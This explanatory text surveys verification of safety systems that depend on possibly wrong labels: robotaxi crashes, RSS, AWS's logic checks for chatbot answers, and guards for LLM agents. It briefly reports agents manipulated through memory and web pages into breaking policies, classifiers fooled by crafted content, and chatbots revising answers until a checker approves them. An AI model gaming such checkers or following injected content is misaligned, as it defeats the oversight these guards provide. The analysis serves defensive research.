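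Contracts can also expose errors that did no harm at the time. In one test, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, and the network detected only two lanes. The mistake had no consequences because the car was moving slowly, so a monitor that watched only the car's position would have reported nothing. The estimate still violated the contract, because the same mistake at a higher speed would have broken the invariant.

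A solver can prove that the contract preserves safety, but nobody can prove that the network always satisfies the contract, for the same reason that nobody can prove a pedestrian classifier correct. Astorga and colleagues rely on testing for the second claim. On images from 800 new runs of the simulator that also produced the training images, the contracts for the 30 good regions separated safe estimates from unsafe ones with about 99.9% accuracy. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, which presents an earlier version of the idea by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, starts from the premise that fully formal verification of perception will remain difficult for the foreseeable future.

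*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes a similar approach to TaxiNet. It analyzes the controller and the plane's movements while allowing the network's estimates to take any value, so its results do not depend on measured error rates. In the right-edge state, one report in five leads to a wrong action, so TaxiNet as tested would not meet a strict contract. Developers could at least use a contract to see which errors to remove first.

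Contracts can also account for weather. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use them to find the range of environmental conditions in which a camera-guided landing system remains stable. An operator could then ground the system outside that range. Establishing the range still depends on sample images from each kind of condition.

A moving vehicle cannot check its estimates against a contract, because the check requires the true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead use the contract to find which true states could have produced an estimate, and let the controller act on the most dangerous of them. If an estimated gap of 20 meters to the car ahead could mean a true gap of 14 to 22 meters, the controller brakes as if it were 14. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control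 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had violated safety. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and in the corrected scenarios the trip took only 2.8% longer on average.

Another neural network produced the sets of possible states, which it had learned from data. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not fully meet the contract's requirements. If a set leaves out the true state, the controller may brake too late because even the most dangerous state in the set is safer than the true one.

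## Self-driving cars and the Cruise collision of October 2023

Label errors have also led to crashes on public roads, and the records of two of these crashes are detailed enough to trace events from the sensor data to the car's movements. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the street because its software had labeled the collision a side impact. Both cars followed written rules that took their inputs from perception software, though neither had a formally proved shield.

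### Nine seconds in San Francisco

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's response, and it hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two firms' reports.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had just set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and knocked her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver drove off.

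| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
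| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, then reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. The *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety), gives the same distance. The woman survived with serious injuries.

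Before the impact, the software was losing track of the pedestrian, but it also registered occupied space in front of the car, which was enough to trigger an emergency stop whether or not it recognized a person.

### From a raised leg to a pullover

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a subsystem that decides, after a collision, whether the car should pull over out of traffic or stay put. The decision depends on who else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

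The software inferred the location of the impact from the tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the collision, the woman was so close that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected very little of her. According to Exponent's report, excerpted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), only her raised leg was in view, bent out toward the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

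A second label was wrong. The pullover was supposed to take the car to the outermost lane, but the car was already there and failed to recognize it because of an error in its map. Cruise said in a blog post that the side-impact label led to the pullover and that the map error was a contributing factor.

| Step | In the software | In the street |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Pedestrian beside the car | Pedestrian in front of the car |
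| Collision label | Side impact | Frontal impact |
| Map | Not in the outermost lane | In the outermost lane |
| Response under the rule | Pull over | Emergency stop |

Given its inputs, the rule did what it was written to do. Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

Another false label ended the dragging. The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, but one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the others. A diagnostic program labeled this a failed wheel speed sensor, and the rule for a failed sensor was to stop. (Quinn Emanuel's report says it was the left rear wheel, Koopman's timeline the left front.)

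### Was the rule at fault too?

By Cruise's account, the correct label would have led to an emergency stop, so the wrong label caused the dragging.

Koopman thinks the rule was also badly designed. The software had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, then lost track of her and braked for an object that it presumed might be a person. Koopman argues that after that, a car should not move off by itself until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous. If the software failed to locate a person in front of the car, this rule would keep the car stopped, whereas Cruise's rule allowed it to move.

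Koopman's rule would leave more cars stuck. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for robotaxis that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. A short wait would have helped in the October 2023 collision. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

Sources also disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman. Cruise called the impact unavoidable, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman points out that, by Exponent's own analysis, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted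 that she would be out of it in time. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the impact, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them.

Most of the evidence comes from Cruise's side. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favorably as possible.

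On November 2, 2023, Cruise submitted a recall of the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October collision, and estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's chief executive had earlier called the crash an "edge case" and declined to ground the fleet.

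Cruise later accepted Quinn Emanuel's criticism of its dealings with regulators and agreed to pay $1.5 million because two of its crash reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025). According to that document, Cruise vehicles had hit pedestrians in five incidents, three of which caused injuries.

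### Tempe and the changing label

A single wrong label led to the wrong maneuver in San Francisco, whereas in Tempe the label kept changing and the software's rules made each change more harmful.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed how the system had labeled the woman and the path it had predicted for her.

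| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
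| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict a path, the system combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on the object's label. A vehicle or a bicycle, for example, normally follows its lane. But whenever the label changed, the system discarded the past positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually treated the woman as stationary again. When it kept a label long enough to calculate a speed, it predicted that she would ride or drive along the next lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk straight across. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

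The lost time mattered more than any single label. When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 meters away. It needed about 42 meters to stop, given that the system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. A correct prediction at that point could still have prevented the crash. When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 meters were left.

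The system then delayed emergency braking for another second, as Uber had programmed it to do out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. After the delay, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. By a rough calculation, braking 1.2 seconds before impact within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, so the earlier prediction errors contributed more to the collision than the delay did.

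The human operator was supposed to catch such failures, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber changed its system to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to stop delaying emergency braking. Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it labeled the woman a pedestrian at 88 meters and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation included other improvements, so it does not show how much each change contributed. But keeping the past positions would help even if the label stayed wrong, because the system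 can measure an object's movement without knowing what the object is.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Uber and Cruise had not proved that their rules were safe. The best-known attempt to base driving rules on a proof comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its central rule sets a minimum distance to the car ahead:

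d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

The rear car travels at speed *vᵣ* and the front car at *v_f*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car can brake at up to *B*. If the formula gives a negative result, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 15 m/s (34 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car covers 7.75 meters and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs 32 meters to stop. The front car can stop in 14.1 meters, so the safe distance is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 meters.

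*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. Here the condition is a gap larger than d, and the proper response is to brake. A proof shows that if the condition holds when the response begins, the response avoids a collision. A runtime monitor can then allow any driving while the condition holds and switch to the proper response when the condition fails.

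Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for RSS to guarantee that a car following its rules never causes a crash. The guarantee doesn't cover every crash the car might be in, because a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if one of its neighbors swerves into it. If all road users follow the rules, there are no crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that, under RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if it did not follow the proper response once the situation became unsafe. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the approach to cars with human drivers, and its guarantee also holds when all road users comply.

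Like most shield proofs, this one assumes perfect perception. If the front car in the example is traveling at 12 m/s but the perception software reports 15, the rule still accepts a distance of 25.7 meters, although the true safe distance is 30.8.

Like the braking rule of Hunt and colleagues, RSS gives no protection from an undetected object. Any movement was dangerous while the woman in San Francisco was under the Cruise car, but the software was not tracking her, so an RSS module that relied on its object list would not have forbidden the pullover. The blame also depends on which data an investigator uses. The car would have obeyed the rules according to its own object list, but the video shows that it broke them when it dragged her.

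### Multiplying the error rates of sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from driving decisions. They want at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. RSS is meant to replace such tests for driving decisions. Sensing still needs testing, but it can be tested on recordings, because the way the car drives affects what a camera sees much less than it affects how other drivers react. They claim about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough.

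This saving depends on redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. Suppose each of two systems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000. If the errors are independent, the probability that both make one in the same hour is (1/32,000)², or about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that a single system has an error rate no higher than one in 32,000 hours takes about 96,000 hours without an error.

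The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail for unrelated reasons. Cameras, radar and lidar have different weaknesses, and darkness, for example, affects a camera much more than a radar. But thick fog can impair both cameras and lidar, and an oddly shaped load on a truck may be missing from every system's training data.

Suppose something makes both systems fail at the same time once in a million hours. The joint error rate is then at least a thousand times the target and equals the fatality rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for human drivers. A test of 100,000 hours would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. Even if just 1% of one system's errors coincide with errors in the other, the joint rate is about 300 times the target.

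Testers could avoid assuming independence by measuring the joint error rate directly, but that would again take billions of hours. Two sensors are still safer than one, but the tests can't show that they are 32,000 times safer. Repeated readings from one classifier raise the same problem, although errors from different types of sensor are more likely to be independent.

The two crashes show that redundant sensors can also fail to help when the software mishandles what they detect. Uber's car had radar, lidar and cameras, and it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But all the detections went into the same path prediction, which did not allow for someone walking across the road there. Another sensor would not have changed that. In the San Francisco crash, a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly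 detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, so the second sensor did not correct the first.

The Volvo in Tempe also had a more independent safeguard, factory-installed emergency braking with its own sensors and software. Uber's system turned it off during automated driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, so the systems were not fully independent. Another was that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

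Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it shows that the braking rule would have worked with correct labels, but not how often the labels would have been correct.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car's actions can affect what its sensors see, and they propose augmenting the recorded data to address this. But the view that misled Cruise's software, of a person against the front bumper with one leg raised, occurs only in a collision, so even 100,000 hours of recorded ordinary driving may not contain an example.

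### Hazards without a malfunction

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for failures of electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers a case that ISO 26262 does not, in which all of a car's parts work as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. Its term for the underlying weaknesses is "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification and limits on performance, such as a classifier's accuracy. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behavior.

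Both crashes fit this description. In San Francisco, the triggering condition was a person so close to the bumper that the lidar could barely detect her. The wrong position was a performance limit, and Koopman's objection to the pullover rule concerns the specification. In Tempe, the specification did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, which resulted in wrong labels.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from known ones, and test for unknown ones. They have to justify the level of risk they accept, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for perception and doesn't require a proof that a classifier is correct. Finding, reducing and monitoring perception errors is a realistic approach, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem of rare failures.

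### School buses and safety records

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, has had problems of both kinds. In May 2025, it recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because they risked hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. Perception was the more likely cause, since thin or hanging objects are hard to detect and no sensible driving rule would allow a car to drive into them.

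The school bus cases are harder to classify. In the fall of 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped first, so it had probably detected the bus. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. If so, the software labeled the predicate "bus is loading or unloading" false while children were getting off. But a more cautious rule could have kept the car waiting beside any stopped school bus whose signals it could not see.

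The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar incidents, including some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. That many incidents in one city suggest a systematic fault rather than an occasional hidden sign, but they don't establish whether the fault was in recognizing the signals or in deciding when to proceed.

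Waymo responds to safety concerns by saying that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Its researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, the cars had 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company produced the analysis itself, but it measures injuries on real roads, which no test of a classifier can do. It is less informative about rare faults. If Waymo's cars had a defect as rare as the one in Cruise's collision software, they would have about six serious collisions over that distance at the higher end of Cruise's estimated rate, and more likely than not none at the lower end.

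## Translating text into logic for automated checks

Cars and robots get their labels from sensor readings, but a labeling function can also take text as input. If a company wants its chatbot's answers about refunds or sick leave to follow its written policy, software can check them once the policy and the answers are translated into logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has offered such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks, to all its customers since August 2025. A solver proves whether an answer follows from the policy, but language models determine which predicates the text makes true.

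### From a policy document to a verdict

The service's developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Before the chatbot goes into use, a language model reads the policy piece by piece and writes variables and rules. In their example, a park charges 75% of its regular fee in the low season, which becomes

isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

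Each variable also gets an English description, such as "Whether the admission day is in the low season". Staff can read the rules, test them on examples and correct them, although this takes patience with long documents. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (what the answer claims), using only the policy's variables. In the published tests, three translations ran in parallel. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once, then counts how many translations imply "if P, then C". By default, the service reports an ambiguous translation unless all of them do. If they agree, the solver compares the claim with the policy's rules, M.

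| Verdict | What the solver has shown |
|---|---|
| Impossible | P contradicts M |
| Invalid | M and P together make C false |
| Valid | M and P together make C true |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open |

The solver establishes "valid" by showing that M, P and "not C" cannot all be true. If M and P contradicted each other, this check would succeed for every C, so the service tests for "impossible" first.

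The solver can catch mistakes that language models make. In the park example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The price is $35.75 with the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. But the visitor can buy $15 of credit for $9, which lowers the discount to 25% but brings the total to $35.34. The solver found this combination. Two Claude models from 2025 considered the credit, dismissed it as more expensive, and accepted the chatbot's answer.

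### One wrong truth value

Suppose a staff handbook lets employees carry unused leave over into the next year unless their contract is temporary. That gives two rules:

1. not contractIsTemporary → canCarryOverLeave
2. contractIsTemporary → not canCarryOverLeave

A manager asks a chatbot about a new employee: "She is covering for a colleague until spring. Can she carry over her leave?" The chatbot says yes, which is wrong because the employee has a fixed-term contract. But the manager never mentions a contract, so the automated check's verdict depends on how "covering for a colleague until spring" is translated into logic.

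| Value in the translation | Verdict on the answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| contractIsTemporary is true | Invalid |
| contractIsTemporary is false | Valid |
| No value | Satisfiable |

The proof in the middle row has three lines. Her contract is not temporary (the premise). If a contract is not temporary, its holder can carry over leave (rule 1). Therefore, she can carry over her leave. The inference is valid, and an independent proof checker would accept it, but the premise is false. The company might keep the proof on file, since AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends logging the rules behind each "valid" verdict for audits.

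The bottom row shows that a missing value does much less damage than a wrong one. If the value is missing, the solver would report that the answer depends on the contract, and the chatbot could ask about it. Comparing three translations helps if they give different values, but the three models, like the networks in an ensemble, may all make the same mistake.

AWS warns in its documentation that the translation "may contain errors" and that the verdict is reliable if the translation is right. Its *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of an employee with two years of service, which a translation can record as 2 in a variable that counts months. The usual remedy is a better description of the variable. For the manager's sentence, the description might read, "Set to true if the person works for a fixed period, including as cover for an absent colleague."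 That would fix this case, but it could mislabel a permanent employee who has taken on a colleague's duties until spring. The manager's sentence could describe either person, so telling them apart requires the employment record.

A translation can also leave out something that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether it is fake, the verdict may be "valid". The service will probably list the untranslated words next to the verdict, but it never blocks an answer, so the customer's software has to check that list.

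### What the 99% counts

The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define the figure in its title. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) puts it as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The nearest figure in the developers' paper is a soundness of 99.4%, which has a narrower meaning:

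soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

An and colleagues measured it on 563 question-answer pairs, 377 with right answers and 186 with wrong ones. They made most of the wrong answers by altering right ones, for instance by reversing a claim or removing a condition. Nobody had corrected the automatically written rules. They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

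| | Approved as "valid" | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 |

The ten wrong approvals are 0.6% of all decisions, which is where the 99.4% figure comes from. But they are 5.6% of the 179 approvals, so about one in 18 approved answers was wrong. The service approved only 14.9% of the right answers. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%.

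A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score well on this measure by withholding approval, and they also report the share of right answers that the checker approves. They chose the measure because their customers run thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a conversation will end in a wrong approval. That is a sensible question, but the result depends heavily on how accurate the chatbot is. If a chatbot is right 99.5% of the time, approving everything it writes without any logical check gives a soundness of 99.5%.

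The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how often the chatbot's answers are wrong. At the error rates in this test, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong if one answer in 20 were wrong, and 11% if half were.

The same test included other checkers, some of which simply ask a language model to judge the answer.

| Checker | Soundness | Right answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
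|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judgments agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One language model with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| LINC, an earlier text-to-logic system | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

The service's approvals were only slightly more likely to be correct than those of the language-model judges, and it approved far fewer right answers. Its advantage in soundness comes largely from approving fewer answers overall. Ten errors are also a small basis for comparison, especially since each case ran three times and the ten could come from as few as four different answers. In an earlier version of the paper, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues published under the same title in 2025, 13 of 176 approvals (7.4%) were wrong.

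The table also suggests that the three translations are far from independent. With one translation, the service approved 27 of the 558 wrong answers, or 4.8%. If three translations went wrong independently at that rate, all three would go wrong together in about one in 9,000 cases, so the test should have contained no wrong approvals, but it contained ten. Some of these may come from mistakes in the policy's rules, which affect all three translations alike.

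People can correct those rules, which took the developers several hours in a case study on an airline's refund policy. Before the corrections, the service approved 11 of 44 right answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterward, it approved 20 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. With only 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be about 15%, and about two-thirds of the test cases had been used in making the corrections.

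Some of the mistakes were ordinary misreadings. The document denies refunds to everyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions much later, and the automatic translation missed that the exceptions modify the earlier rule. The error surfaced when the solver returned "impossible" for a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board. In other places the policy was unclear. It offers a refund for a delay of five hours but does not specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify, so no translator can resolve the question correctly from the text.

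An and colleagues argue that rejecting a correct answer isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Revising an answer until a checker accepts it carries the same risk as training a robot against a faulty labeler. Limited evidence suggests that this service is resistant to this problem. After up to ten rounds on 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, it approved one answer, while the four alternatives tested the same way each approved between 9 and 14.

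### Can software check the translation?

Some researchers try to verify the translation instead of relying on agreement between models. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then uses a solver to compare the two logical versions. On a separate measure, rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed. But the test misses a mistake that appears in both logical versions. If the first translation turns "covering for a colleague" into "has a permanent contract", the round trip will reproduce the wrong phrase and the two versions will match.

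*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses linguistic analysis to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. The certificate assumes that a person would accept every reading the analysis produces. Even then, the certificate covers only what the sentence means, and the leave example needs a fact that the sentence does not contain. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adds that a sentence in ordinary language may not correspond to any single formal concept.

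In June 2026, AWS added a feature that automatically rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less common (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This should help the service approve more right answers. It does not directly address mistakes that all the translators share, because those never show up as ambiguous.

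A correct translation and a correct proof can still leave the reader with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people routinely infer more from a statement than logic allows. Suppose the handbook lets every employee carry over leave, and the chatbot writes, "Employees with ten years of service can carry over leave." A solver will confirm this, but an employee with two years of service will probably conclude that they can't carry over leave. Chan and colleagues propose using language models to look for such misleading conclusions, since these models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

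### Guards for software agents

An agent built on a language model can send email, run programs and move money, so developers want to check its actions before it takes them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates, and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user for confirmation.

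Some predicates are easier to check for agents that work inside a computer than for cars. A guard can read the recipient of a transfer directly from the command the agent is about to send, whereas a car has to infer from pixels whether a pedestrian is ahead. Other predicates don't correspond to any field in the command, so the guard can't read them directly.

| Predicate | How the guard gets its value |
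|---|---|
| The transfer is larger than a set limit | Reads the amount |
| The web address is on an approved list | Looks up the address |
| The file is in a protected folder | Reads the file path |
| The recipient is a family member | Looks up the recipient in a list |
| The message contains private information | Judges the text |
| The content is harmful | Judges the text or image |

The perfect-perception assumption is close to true for the first four rows, apart from ordinary software bugs. A proof that the agent never writes to a protected folder can therefore hold for the real computer, not just for a model of it.

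Exact predicates often stand in for vaguer ones. A company may want to stop its agent from sending information to people who shouldn't see it. The guard can check exactly whether the recipient's address belongs to the company, but that rule blocks a contract that a client is waiting for and allows the agent to send the payroll to the entire staff. The label is correct in both cases, and the fault is in the specification. Wang and colleagues' example has a similar gap. Their user regularly sends money to a son named Bob. If the user one day means a new colleague named Bob and the agent picks the son, the recipient is on the family list, so the money goes to the wrong person without the user being asked.

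Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. For a programming agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs, but by their published counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 cases where the agent tried to run code, or 79%. The higher figure fits if one excludes two categories where the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw.

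With the rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out no dangerous tasks in any of the ten hazard categories. It had previously carried out 79% of them in the worst category, breaking and dropping things. One rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the car complied with traffic law every time.

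These results are good for known hazards, but they give little evidence about hazards nobody has listed, because people wrote the programming agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, using a tenth of the cases as examples, they stopped 87% of the remaining risky programs. With no examples, o1 wrote driving rules that prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. For the household robot, the results section gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, while the abstract calls the same number precision and gives a recall of 70.96%. If the abstract is right, 29% of the dangerous cases got through.

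*VeriGuard* (2025) adds a proof to the automated check. A language model writes a short program, called a policy function, and formal conditions that the program has to meet. After a verifier proves that the program meets them, the program checks each action before the agent carries it out. If one condition is "block the message when it contains private information", the proof rules out a bug that lets such a message through. But the proof takes as given the input that marks a message as containing private information or not.

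### Predicates that a model has to judge

Written policies for web agents consist largely of judged predicates. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) presents a guard that extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and company handbooks and writes them in linear temporal logic. Before each action, the guard retrieves the rules that apply and assigns truth values to their predicates by searching the agent's history, asking a specially trained model yes-or-no questions, and calling content-moderation classifiers. It then uses model checking to determine which rules the action would break.

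That result does not settle the matter, because the guard gives each rule a learned weight. Chen and colleagues do this because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too many harmless actions. The guard compares the probability its model assigns to taking the action with the probability of not taking it, and allows the action if the difference is at least ε. Suppose an action breaks one rule with weight θ and no other rule applies. The difference is then

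(1 − e^θ) / (1 + e^θ)

This is −0.76 with a weight of 2 and −0.24 with a weight of 0.5. If the operator tolerates differences down to −0.3, the guard blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second. The model checker has confirmed a violation in both cases, but its formal verdict is one input to the guard's statistical decision.

Chen and colleagues tested the guard on about 3,000 recorded runs in six web environments, including an online shop and a discussion forum. They had manipulated agents into breaking specific policies, through the agents' memory in half of the tests and through the web pages they visited in the other half. Human annotators reviewed every label.

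| Guard | Accuracy | False alarms | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in its instructions | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% |
| GPT-4o checking one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% |

Breaking the policy into rules helps, but the guard still missed about one broken rule in ten, a very high miss rate by the standards of a proof. When the guard gave the agent feedback at each step in live use, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on a software development site and from 68% to 81% on a map site, so the agent still broke the rules in many of them. People can also deliberately create content that a classifier will mislabel, so error rates measured on ordinary text are too low for a guard that faces attackers.

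Newer systems divide the work similarly. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model extracts the facts and a solver does the reasoning. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reviews contracts against a company's negotiating rules by asking a language model many small factual questions and combining the answers with logic. It identifies the vague wording of the rules as the main obstacle. When a language model judged the contracts by itself, making the rules more explicit raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. Across ten runs of the full system, 97% of decisions were identical. This consistency is useful for a legal department, but it doesn't show that the decisions are correct, because the model could misread a clause the same way in every run.

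### When people disagree about the label

A personnel file can show whether a contract is temporary, but there is often no right answer to whether something is "private" or "harmful", because careful people who know all the facts still label the same case differently.

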